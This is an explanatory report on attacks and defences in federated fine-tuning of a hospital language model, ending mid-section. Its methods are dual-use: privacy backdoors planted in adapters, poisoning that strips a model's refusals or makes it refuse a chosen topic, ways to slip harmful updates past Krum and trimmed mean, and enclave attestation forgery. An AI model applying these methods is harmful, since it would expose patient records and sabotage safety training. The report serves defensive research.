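Sami and colleagues designed such an attack for LoRA. The coordinator alters the base model so that it adds a large, distinctive marker to the token vector at each position and passes the vectors through its layers almost unchanged. The coordinator also sets $A$ so that each column of $B$'s gradient is dominated by the token at one chosen position. A matrix of rank $r$ can therefore reveal $r$ tokens, and different layers can reveal different positions. With rank 4, four layers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language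 model, were enough to recover nearly all of a 16-token text. The attack recovered at least 97.8% of tokens in batches of eight texts and 42% to 52% in batches of 64.

The altered model no longer works as a language model. Sami and colleagues accept this because the attack needs only one round, and they assume that clients do not watch their training closely. The models they tested store a table of position vectors that the attacker can edit. Llama calculates positions with a fixed formula instead, so the attacker would need another way to mark them. A simple defence is for the hospitals to download the base model from Meta, compare its cryptographic hash with the published one, and accept only adapters from the coordinator.

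In *NeuroImprint*, an attack from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, the base model stays intact. The coordinator instead supplies a special adapter beside the embedding table. The attack relies on a property of a single neuron with input $x$, weights $w$, bias $b$ and output $h = w \cdot x + b$ when it is active:

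$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x$ exactly. In this attack, $x$ is a compressed copy of an entire training sample. If several samples activate the same neuron, their contributions mix, so the coordinator tries to give each sample its own neuron. All the neurons have the same weights, but each responds only when $w \cdot x$ falls in its own narrow interval. The coordinator chooses the intervals using public text similar to the training text.

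The design also works with AdamW, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning language models. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, which normally blend many samples. But if only one sample activates a neuron, the averages for that neuron contain gradients from that sample alone.

Shi and colleagues tested ten clients with 800 samples each. Each client took 16 local steps on batches of 50. In the main tests, which used 2,000 neurons, the coordinator recovered between 53% and 80% of one client's samples (the abstract gives 59% to 79%). The recovered text was nearly perfect with plain gradient descent. With AdamW, near-synonyms replaced many words, but most names and places survived in the published example. Recovery under plain gradient descent fell to 25% when the coordinator prepared the attack with public, general encyclopaedia questions and the client held medical ones.

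Secure aggregation did not stop this attack either. The coordinator sent the other nine clients a version of the layer whose neurons almost never activate, so almost all of that layer's total update came from the target. To prevent this, clients need to confirm with each other that they all received the same model.

The adapter is meant to go unnoticed in normal use. It adds the same number to every dimension of a token's vector, and the next normalisation step removes that number by subtracting the mean. On GPT-2, accuracy with and without the backdoor differed by about one percentage point. However, normalisation in Llama models does not subtract the mean, so this argument does not hold for the hospitals' model.

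The hospitals could not detect the attack from file size. Shi and colleagues report that 2,000 neurons add about 200 MB on Llama 3.2, or 0.1 MB each. They advise using more than twice as many neurons as samples, so 20 would be enough for 8 notes and would add only about 2 MB to the update. The hospitals can look for other signs, such as identical rows of weights and unusual biases. They can also block this version of the attack by accepting only $A$ and $B$ matrices of the agreed shapes, because it needs a full adapter at the embedding table, even though it still worked when the rest of the model used LoRA.

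### How closely the tests match real training

Many attack papers assume the attacker sees the gradient of a single step. The hospitals may take several steps before sending an update, but this alone offers little protection. With plain gradient descent and a fixed embedding table, the first layer's total change is still a weighted sum of token vectors. Li and Li found that SOMP's ROUGE-1 score on GPT-2 was 99% after 2 passes through the local data and 96% after 20.

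The evidence for the client-side attack is less clear. Shrikanth and colleagues say that their clients use FedAvg, but their equation averages raw gradients that all clients calculate at the same shared weights, which is equivalent to FedAvg with a single local step. They also report that recovery did not change across 20 settings with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. The clients' weights may have moved too little in those tests for the difference to matter.

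The choice of optimiser probably matters more. AdamW scales every number in the update separately, so the columns are no longer simple sums of token vectors. When Shrikanth and colleagues had the coordinator apply a similar optimiser to the average, their attack recovered nothing. They caution that an attack designed for that optimiser might still succeed.

The table compares the tests with the hospitals' setup.

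| Attack | Attacker | What the clients train | Largest model tested | Amount of text in the tests | Main obstacle at the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | Curious coordinator | All weights, or LoRA with very short batches | Llama 2 | Up to 128 sequences | At most 16 tokens per update |
| Li and Li | Curious coordinator | All weights | Qwen3-8B | Up to 128 reviews | Feed-forward layers stay frozen |
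| Kalikman and colleagues | Curious coordinator | All weights except the embeddings | Gemma 3 4B | Up to 256 tokens in total (128 on Gemma 3 4B) | Far more tokens than the LoRA rank |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Curious client | All weights | Mistral-7B (reduced attack) | Up to 65,536 tokens, with little recovered at the top | Embeddings and feed-forward layers stay frozen |
| Chen and colleagues | Curious coordinator | Bottleneck adapters | Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 128 short sentences | No such adapters |
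| Sami and colleagues | Malicious coordinator | LoRA | RoBERTa-large | Up to 64 texts, mostly of 16 tokens | Needs an altered base model |
| Shi and colleagues | Malicious coordinator | Special adapter, with or without LoRA elsewhere | Llama 3 8B | 400 to 1,200 samples of up to 512 tokens | Needs an adapter at the embedding table |

None of the curious attackers in the table has recovered notes like the hospitals' from rank-16 LoRA updates. The hospitals should not treat this as a guarantee, because a coordinator can store today's updates and attack them later with better methods. SOMP's results on eight reviews suggest that a curious coordinator could recover much of the text behind each hospital's updates if the hospitals switched to full fine-tuning.

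### Membership inference

An attacker may learn something sensitive without reconstructing a note. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to determine only whether a particular record was in the training data. If the hospitals trained on notes from an HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's record was among them would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

Membership testing is easier than gradient inversion, but it requires a copy of the record or a good guess at it, while gradient inversion requires no prior knowledge of the text. The third step of the client-side attack is a membership test, because it checks whether a given sentence contributed to the update. A coordinator could try the same approach on LoRA updates by calculating the change that a suspected note would cause in $A$ and $B$ and looking for it in a hospital's update. LoRA's low rank should be less of an obstacle here,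 since the coordinator only has to check one candidate instead of searching a whole vocabulary.

People who never see an update can also attempt membership inference on the finished model. Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they were trained on, so an unusually low loss on a patient's note is evidence that the note was in the training data. An attacker can also prompt the finished model to repeat training text it has memorised, but Shi and colleagues note that the attacker cannot control which records come out.

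## Protecting updates with aggregation, noise and secure hardware

LoRA and a verified base model block the published attacks on the hospitals' updates, but a better attack could still succeed. The hospitals can add some protections that hide each update from the coordinator and others that limit what the updates reveal to anyone. Each protection has drawbacks and fails under conditions the hospitals can work out in advance.

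### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose one number in the update is 5 for hospital A, 2 for hospital B and 4 for hospital C. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. A and B choose 30, A and C choose 17, and B and C choose 44. One member of each pair adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock.

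- A sends 5 + 30 + 17 = 52.
- B sends 2 − 30 + 44 = 16.
- C sends 4 − 17 − 44 = −57, which wraps around to 43.

The coordinator adds 52, 16 and 43 to get 111, which wraps around to 11. This is the true sum of 5, 2 and 4, because every mask was added once and subtracted once. The coordinator learns nothing about A's number from the message 52 alone, since for any number A might hold, some choice of masks would have produced 52.

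A real update contains 6.8 million numbers, so in the design that GovTech Singapore describes, the hospitals exchange public keys and derive the masks from them instead of sending the masks. Each pair of hospitals obtains a shared secret and expands it into the same long sequence of random-looking numbers. With 20 hospitals, each one generates 19 sequences, or about 130 million numbers, which is a light load for a server. The upload also grows, because the sum must stay below the point where the arithmetic wraps around. If each value is a 16-bit integer, the sum of 20 values needs 21 bits, and the message grows from 13.6 MB to 17.9 MB. The model loses almost no accuracy, since the only error comes from rounding.

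### When a hospital drops out

Suppose C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks. The coordinator adds the messages from A and B and gets 52 + 16 = 68, but their unmasked values sum to 7. The extra 61 comes from the two masks that C's message would have cancelled.

Bonawitz and colleagues solved this problem in a 2017 protocol that Google later used on phones. At the start of a round, each hospital splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other hospital. The consortium might choose a threshold of 14, so that any 14 shares are enough to rebuild the key and 13 or fewer reveal nothing about it. If C drops out, the coordinator collects shares from the others, rebuilds C's masks and subtracts the 61.

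This repair could let a dishonest coordinator learn a single hospital's value. It could receive C's 43, pretend that C had dropped out, rebuild the masks and compute 43 + 61 = 104, which wraps around to C's true value of 4. Each hospital therefore adds a second, private mask and splits that into shares too. For each hospital, the others reveal their shares of either the key or the private mask, but never both. A lying coordinator can still get both if nine hospitals help it. It tells five of the ten honest hospitals other than C that C dropped out, and tells the other five that C did not. With the nine accomplices' shares of both, the coordinator has 14 shares of each.

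The round fails if fewer than 14 hospitals finish it. This rarely matters for servers that are always on, but phones often go offline. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that the need to stay online through several rounds of messages has limited the use of secure aggregation. Their newer protocol needs only one message from each phone. Adding the encrypted messages also adds their keys, and small committees of phones then help decrypt only the total.

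Another way to cope with dropouts is to use several servers. Each hospital splits its update into random shares, one for each server, and a single share reveals nothing. The servers add up the shares they hold and combine only their totals, so if a hospital drops out before sending anything, there are no leftover masks to remove. PetalGuard, described in *Private Federated Learning Framework for Large Language Models* from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, takes a broadly similar approach. It extends the Flower training software with several servers that aggregate together and a way to handle dropouts, but TII gives no figures for its speed or network traffic. Privacy in such designs also depends on the servers not all colluding, so different organisations should run them.

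### What the sum still reveals

Masks cannot stop an attack that works on the sum, because the coordinator still receives the exact sum. If B and C had both held 0 in the example, the total would have been 5, which is A's number. Shi and colleagues' privacy backdoor deliberately creates this situation by making one layer almost inactive at every hospital except the target. Sami and colleagues also recovered text under secure aggregation by having the coordinator send different models to different clients.

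A sum over a few clients can leak even without such tricks. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked the LoRA updates of image models and recovered meaningful parts of the training images from the sum of four clients' updates. Each client had trained on only one or four images, so this was an easy case. In tests on question-answering language models, *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a coordinator could extract enough information from summed gradients to plan a backdoor. It also notes that secure aggregation does not stop the coordinator from changing the final model.

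Secure aggregation makes inversion harder because the hospitals' sum mixes 40,960 tokens from 20 sites, while a single update covers 2,048. It also prevents the coordinator from linking recovered text to a particular hospital, unless the text names one. But the masks also hide sabotaged updates, and they don't protect text that the finished model has memorised.

### Encrypting the updates

With additively homomorphic encryption, the coordinator can add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It returns the encrypted sum to the hospitals, which alone hold the decryption key. Unlike masking, this also hides the sum from the coordinator. But if one hospital held the whole key and colluded with the coordinator, the two could decrypt every update. The hospitals should split the key so that decryption requires many of them.

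The upload size depends heavily on how many numbers are packed into each encrypted value. In Paillier encryption, a long-established scheme of this type, a typical encrypted value takes 512 bytes and can hold 2,048 bits of data. A hospital that encrypted each of its 6.8 million numbers separately would upload 3.5 GB per round. If it packed 97 numbers of 21 bits into each encrypted value, it would upload 36 MB, about twice as much as with masks.

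*SafeLM* (2026) tests a scheme that combines encryption with compression. On a task with seven categories, ordinary FedAvg sent 450 MB and reached 98.2% accuracy, while SafeLM sent 14 MB and reached 98.0%. The reduction probably comes from the compression, because replacing each 32-bit number with a one-bit sign would make the data 32 times smaller, and 450 MB is about 32 times 14 MB. A baseline that sent signs without encryption also used 14 MB. The paper lists secure aggregation at 14 MB too, although it describes that baseline as uncompressed. The privacy test measured image-style reconstruction error and the recovery of category labels, so it is weak evidence of whether an attacker could read a patient's note.

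### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result, including people who see only the finished model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, state the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and any set $S$ of possible results,

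$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In differential privacy, the protected unit may be one note, one patient or one hospital. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including the unit can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 5.3$, the limit is about 200 times.

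Federated training usually achieves this in two steps:

1. *Clipping* limits the influence of each unit. The consortium sets a maximum length $C$, the clipping norm, and scales down any longer update $u$ to that length: $u / \max(1, \lVert u \rVert / C)$. With $C = 1$, an update of length 3 shrinks to a third of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
2. *Noise* hides the influence that remains. Someone adds a random number from a normal distribution to every coordinate of the summed updates. Its standard deviation is $zC$, where $z$ is the *noise multiplier*.

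Clipping alone can block some attacks. When Sami and colleagues clipped gradients to length 1, their malicious coordinator no longer recovered the text. However, clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, and an attacker who expects clipping might find a way around it.

### The hospitals' privacy budget

Suppose the hospitals want to protect each hospital as a whole, so that the final model reveals little about whether any one of them took part. They train for 100 rounds, all 20 take part in every round, and they choose $z = 10$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. A method of accounting called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) charges $1/(2z^2)$ for each round and adds up the charges:

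$$\rho = \frac{100}{2 \times 10^2} = 0.5$$

A standard bound converts this total into epsilon:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} = 0.5 + 2\sqrt{0.5 \times 11.5} \approx 5.3$$

This definition compares training with and without one hospital. If it instead compared training before and after replacing one hospital's data with different data, the possible change in the sum would double and epsilon would rise to about 11.6. Published values of epsilon are therefore directly comparable only when they use the same definition.

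This modest guarantee requires a lot of noise. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $10C$ per coordinate, which becomes $0.5C$ in the average over 20 hospitals. Over 6,815,744 coordinates, the noise vector in the average has a length of about $0.5C \times \sqrt{6{,}815{,}744} \approx 1{,}300\,C$, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most $C$. With 10,000 clients in every round, the same noise in the sum would be divided by 10,000, reducing its length to about $2.6C$.

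The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. If the hospitals trust nobody to add it for them and do not use secure aggregation, each must fully protect its own update before sending it. The averaged noise is then 4.5 times as long as it would be if a trusted party added it. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) write in *Confidential Federated Computations* that basic federated systems must either add excessive noise to each device's update or assume an honest server. Secure aggregation is a compromise in which each hospital adds a small share of the noise and the coordinator sees only the total of the noisy updates.

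The noise's length exaggerates the damage, however, because the noise spreads over 6.8 million directions, while a useful update points in one. In that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only $0.5C$. If the hospitals' updates agreed perfectly in every round, they would move the model by $100C$ over 100 rounds, while the noise in the same direction would add up to about $5C$. The rest of the noise, about $13{,}000C$ long by then, moves the model at right angles to the useful update. The model may still work if the loss hardly changes in most of those directions. Otherwise the noise ruins it, and the hospitals can find out which happens only by training.

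An attacker can also exploit structure in a noisy update, as Kalikman and colleagues did when they recovered text from gradients with a little added noise. A large noise length therefore doesn't prove that an update is private, just as it doesn't prove that the model is useless. Only epsilon and delta give a privacy guarantee.

### Protecting a note, a patient or a hospital

Most patients don't need protection that covers a whole hospital's data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends protecting each user when training on phones, because each phone's data usually belongs to one person. A hospital's data comes from thousands of people, so the hospitals could instead protect each note by clipping its gradient separately before adding the gradients together.

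If training uses each note in only one of the 100 rounds, the note's privacy loss counts only once, and $z = 1$ gives the same epsilon of 5.3. The noise is ten times smaller, and the average covers 160 notes instead of 20 hospitals. The table compares the options, all with an epsilon of about 5.3 and a delta of 0.00001.

| Protected unit | Who adds the noise | Units averaged per round | Length of the averaged noise |
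|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | Each hospital, for its own update | 20 | 5,800 times the clipping norm |
| One hospital | Added once, to the sum | 20 | 1,300 |
| One of 10,000 clients | Added once, to the sum | 10,000 | 2.6 |
| One note, used once | Each hospital, for its own update | 160 | 73 |
| One note, used once | Added once, to the sum | 160 | 16 |

Larger batches reduce the noise further. If each hospital trained on 800 notes per round instead of 8, the noise length in the last row would fall to 0.16 times the clipping norm. Each hospital would need 80,000 notes for 100 rounds, which a large hospital might have. A small consortium with many records can therefore train usefully under differential privacy, as long as it protects individual records rather than whole hospitals.

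A guarantee that covers single notes gives weaker protection to a patient who has many. If ten of a patient's notes take part in ten different rounds, $\rho$ rises to 5 and epsilon to about 20. For hospitals, the best unit to protect is probably the patient. They could group each patient's notes and clip the group as one unit, or limit how many notes any patient contributes.

GovTech Singapore sets no official limit on epsilon. In its guide, it asks teams to record for each deployment how they chose the clipping norm and noise multiplier, the privacy budget they expect to use, and who accepted the remaining risk. The hospitals should also record the protected unit, because "epsilon 5.3" alone could apply to any row of the table.

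### Noise in LoRA's two matrices

LoRA needs less noise in total than full fine-tuning because it trains far fewer numbers. But the model uses the product of $B$ and $A$, so noise in one matrix multiplies noise in the other. If $N_B$ and $N_A$ are the noise matrices, the model receives

$$(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A$$

*DP-FedLoRA* (2025) shows that the three noise terms average to zero and concludes that the noise does not bias the model. Individual errors can still be large. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, both equal to 1, and the noise in each is either +3 or −3. The four possible products are 16, −8, −8 and 4. Their average is the correct value of 1, but a training run gets only one of these products.

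The last term causes most of the distortion when there is a lot of noise. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, calculated that its power grows with the fourth power of the noise multiplier, while the power of the other two terms grows with the square. Liu and colleagues found that LoRA distorted a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix less than full fine-tuning did when there was little noise, but more when there was a lot.

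The simplest remedy is to freeze $A$ after its random initialization and train only $B$, which removes $N_A$. For the hospitals, this would cut the number of trained values from 6.8 million to 2.6 million. In the 20-hospital case, the noise length would fall from 1,300 to about 810 times the clipping norm. However, the model can then learn only changes that the fixed $A$ allows.

Liu and colleagues instead alternate between the matrices, training $B$ in one local step and $A$ in the next. An optional filter then averages each gradient value with its neighbours to smooth out some of the noise. They argue that alternating eliminates the product of the two noises. This is true within a single step, but the noise from one step is still in $B$ when the next step adds noise to $A$, so multiplying the trained matrices can bring back the product of the noises.

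Wen and colleagues add noise only while training $B$ but still let both matrices change. Each client sends a compressed form of its product $BA$, and the coordinator uses the combined result to find the most important directions. The clients then project their matrices onto those directions, and the coordinator builds a new $A$ and $B$ from the projections. This also avoids the error from averaging $A$ and $B$ separately, but requires two exchanges in every round.

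### Measured losses of accuracy

Both papers mainly report improvements over other private methods. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy 16.83% higher than the best alternative at $\varepsilon = 1$, on an image classifier. Wen and colleagues report gains of up to 11.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 46% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 13-billion-parameter model. These large gains suggest that the older methods lost much of their accuracy under strong noise, but they do not show how far the new methods fall short of training without noise. Both papers also define privacy for a single training example, so their results do not measure protection for a whole hospital.

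*SafeLM* compares training with and without noise. Adding noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$ reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 93.8%, more than tripling the error rate. The task was to choose among seven categories, which is easier than writing a discharge summary, so the hospitals should not expect a drop this small at the same epsilon.

The best evidence from real use comes from Google's phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of two English models with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a zCDP budget of 0.215, against 0.641 for the existing one. With the hospitals' delta, these correspond to epsilons of about 3.4 and 6.1. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same. Google averaged the contributions of 6,500 devices in each round and drew on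 millions of devices in total, so the result is better evidence for the calculation for 10,000 clients than for a consortium of 20. The largest model Google has trained with this system has 10 million parameters.

### Replacing words before training

Token obfuscation changes the training text. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace each token with a "shadow" token that has a different meaning but a similar embedding. An attacker who inverts the gradient recovers the shadow text instead of the original, such as a patient's note.

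GHOST first lists each token's nearest neighbours in the embedding table. It removes those that are likely to have a related meaning, including other forms of the same word, such as "went" for "go". It then tries the remaining candidates in each position of a sentence and keeps the ones that produce activations closest to the original sentence's across all the model's layers. The hospital trains on the resulting sentences.

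Feng and colleagues tested 21 models, including versions of BERT and Llama. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and attackers who knew exactly how the method worked did not do much better. Classifiers reached F1 scores of up to 0.92 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), and text generators reached perplexities as low as 5.45. Feng and colleagues describe both results as comparable to those from training on the original text.

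The preparation takes considerable computation. If every token had ten candidates, a single pass over a 256-token note would require 2,560 runs of the model, and the method makes repeated passes. If training replaces one drug's name with another token, the model may also write fluent discharge summaries with the wrong drug, a problem that perplexity does not measure. Unlike differential privacy, GHOST gives no mathematical limit on what a future attacker could recover. The hospitals should treat GHOST as experimental and check drug names and doses separately before relying on it.

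### Computing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines. The main versions for servers are Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine.

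Before sending anything, a hospital needs evidence that the enclave is real and runs the agreed program, which *attestation* provides. The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the enclave, then signs a report containing that fingerprint using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the fingerprint of code it has reviewed.

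Google's new keyboard system uses attestation to control what happens to data after it leaves a phone:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the exact training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it.
2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its training data under that policy and uploads it.
3. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, gives the decryption key only to enclaves that match the policy. The keys expire after a set time.
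4. The training program adds noise inside the enclave and releases only the protected model.

The key service also records how far training has progressed. If a machine fails, the program can resume only from a point after its last release. This prevents an operator from rerunning a round to get a second result with different noise, which would reveal more in combination with the first than either result does alone.

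Because all the data is available before training starts, the program can space out each phone's contributions. No phone contributed more than 3 times in 5,000 rounds, whereas some contributed 8 times under the old system. For one English model, this reduced the noise multiplier needed for a given privacy guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16. Training the model for the live test took three weeks instead of two months.

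The hospitals would have to decide whether their agreements allow encrypted patient notes to leave their buildings. They could instead keep the notes and send only updates to an enclave, which would sum the updates and add the noise. This suits their adapters, which are smaller than the largest model Google has trained this way. Training the full 8-billion-parameter model inside enclaves would be much harder, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger models may need enclaves with graphics processors.

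### Attacks on enclaves

To encrypt large memories quickly, server enclaves leave out some protections. The same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted value, and the processor cannot check whether the value it reads is the latest one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies the repeated encrypted values as a major root cause of two physical attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory module and its slot.

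The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reads memory traffic without altering it. The researchers recorded the encrypted values that appeared while Intel's software signed an attestation report. They matched repeated values against a table to work out the signing key, then used the key to sign false reports for machines without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation report from another computer as their own, and ran a language model application outside any enclave while it appeared to be protected. WireTap, an earlier attack, works in a similar way on older memory.

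Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can read or change protected data through one of them. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that drops writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data that the attacker has chosen. On Intel TDX, this is enough to forge an attestation report.

Other attacks need no interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two of them. While an AMD server starts up, Mior corrupts the table that records who owns each page of memory. It succeeded in all 1,000 attempts and could also forge attestation reports. Skyfall makes a protected virtual machine fail to start and reads data left in the processor's cache. In another software attack, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the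 secret from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Cost of parts | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | Interposer | $159 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
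| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | No special parts | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | No special parts | AMD SEV-SNP |

The cost estimates come from the researchers and, for WireTap, from Keysight (2025). They include parts but not expertise, though the designs for DDRop are public.

Manufacturers are fixing the flaws behind the software attacks. According to The Hacker News, AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall to August 2026 and planned to give server makers further firmware in November and December. However, AMD announced no mitigation for the physical attack TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it does not count physical attacks among the threats that SEV-SNP addresses. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail*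 (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also says that a software update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory.

Forged reports are especially dangerous because a hospital could mistake a distant machine for the one it meant to use. Attested connections have a related weakness even when the reports are genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research in which an attacker silently redirected a connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

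The hospitals can still benefit from an enclave if they choose its location carefully. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the design assumes the company housing the server may run hostile software but will not tamper with the chips. A guarded data centre makes tampering harder, though a rogue technician or a court order could still give someone access. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors in known secure locations. A volunteer's home computer would not qualify, because its owner can open the case.

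The hospitals also don't have to rely on the hardware alone. Gascón and Raykova run their aggregation protocol inside an enclave, so each phone's data stays encrypted even there until it has been added to a total. The same arrangement would work for the hospitals' updates, and an attacker would then have to both break into the enclave and defeat the masks to read a hospital's update.

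## Detecting malicious participants in federated fine-tuning

Masks and enclaves keep a hospital's update private, but they don't protect against a hospital that sends a harmful one. An intruder who controls a hospital's server can follow the protocol exactly and still do damage by choosing what the model trains on. The coordinator can only examine the update's numbers or test how the resulting model behaves.

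In published tests on language models, older rules for limiting bad updates often do poorly. A newer classifier does far better against the kinds of attack in its training examples, but its designers did not test it against an attacker who tries to evade it. The coordinator can also retrain the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which undoes much of the damage without identifying the culprit but may reduce the model's accuracy.

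### How harmful examples weaken refusals

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can undo that training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning all of a model's weights on 100 malicious examples is enough to do this, and that even harmless data can weaken refusals.

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on federated training that uses this weakness. The attack, which later work calls FedLLM-Attack, does not require tampering with the update itself. Ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA. Seven trained on ordinary conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chats with language models. The other three trained on dangerous requests paired with compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research.

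The researchers then gave the model harmful requests and had another language model, MD-Judge, classify each answer. The share of safe answers fell from 66.15% with only honest clients to 25.96% with three malicious ones. General helpfulness hardly changed, at 4.19 and 4.14 out of 10, so a coordinator that tested only ordinary tasks would have missed the attack.

Ye and colleagues started from a version of Llama 2 without Meta's safety training, so the model had to learn most of its refusals from the honest clients. Models with safety training are vulnerable too. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), Li, Ngai and colleagues attacked four of them, with success rates of up to 80%, while training less than 1% of the weights.

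Tao and colleagues repeated the FedLLM-Attack experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ten clients had 500 examples each, and three clients were drawn at random for each of the 100 rounds. The table shows their results with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat.

| Malicious clients | MD-Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | MD-Judge, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.77 | 2.72 | 96.15 |
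| 20% | 20.77 | 3.18 | 66.92 |
| 30% | 14.81 | 3.18 | 44.23 |
| 40% | 7.31 | 3.28 | 39.81 |
| 50% | 7.69 | 3.34 | 24.42 |

With two malicious clients out of ten, a random draw of three leaves both out in 47% of rounds, yet Llama's safety score still fell by 55 points. But a low score does not prove sabotage, because Llama scored only 53.85 with no malicious clients when the honest clients trained on WildChat, another collection of conversations.

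An attacker may also want the model to refuse more often. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test with ten LoRA clients in which malicious clients trained the shared model to refuse a chosen topic. General helpfulness and safety began to decline only when 20% of the clients were malicious. An intruder could use this method to stop the hospitals' model from summarising notes about addiction treatment, and a test that rewards refusals would not reveal it.

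### Three older rules on five small updates

A plain average fails against even one malicious participant, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same holds for every rule that adds the updates in fixed proportions. Robust aggregation instead limits the effect of outlying updates. Three examples are:

- *Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, measures the squared distance between every two updates. With $n$ updates, of which the designer expects at most $f$ to be malicious, each update's score is the sum of its distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.
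- *Trimmed mean* treats each number in the update separately. It sorts the clients' values, drops the same count of values from the top and the bottom, and averages the others.
- *FLAME* compares the directions of the updates. It groups updates that point in similar directions, removes those outside the main group, shortens unusually long ones and adds noise.

Suppose five hospitals each send an update of two numbers. Three general hospitals send A = (4, 1), B = (5, 2) and C = (3, 2). A children's hospital, whose notes differ from the others', sends D = (1, 6). The fifth hospital, E, is malicious. The four honest updates average (3.25, 2.75).

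| Rule | E sends (40, −40) | E sends (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (10.6, −5.8) | (3.4, 2.6) |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (4, 1.7) | (3.7, 2) |
| Krum with $f = 1$ | A's update, (4, 1) | E's update, (4, 2) |
| Grouping by direction, as in FLAME | Keeps A, B and C | Keeps A, B, C and E |

All three robust rules stop the crude attack in the middle column. In the last column, E trains on harmful text, but its update lies among those of the general hospitals. Its squared distance to each of A, B and C is 1, so its Krum score is 1 + 1 = 2. A, B and C each score 3 and the children's hospital scores 45, so Krum chooses the malicious update. The trimmed mean drops both of the children's hospital's numbers and keeps both of E's.

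### Why harmful updates get through

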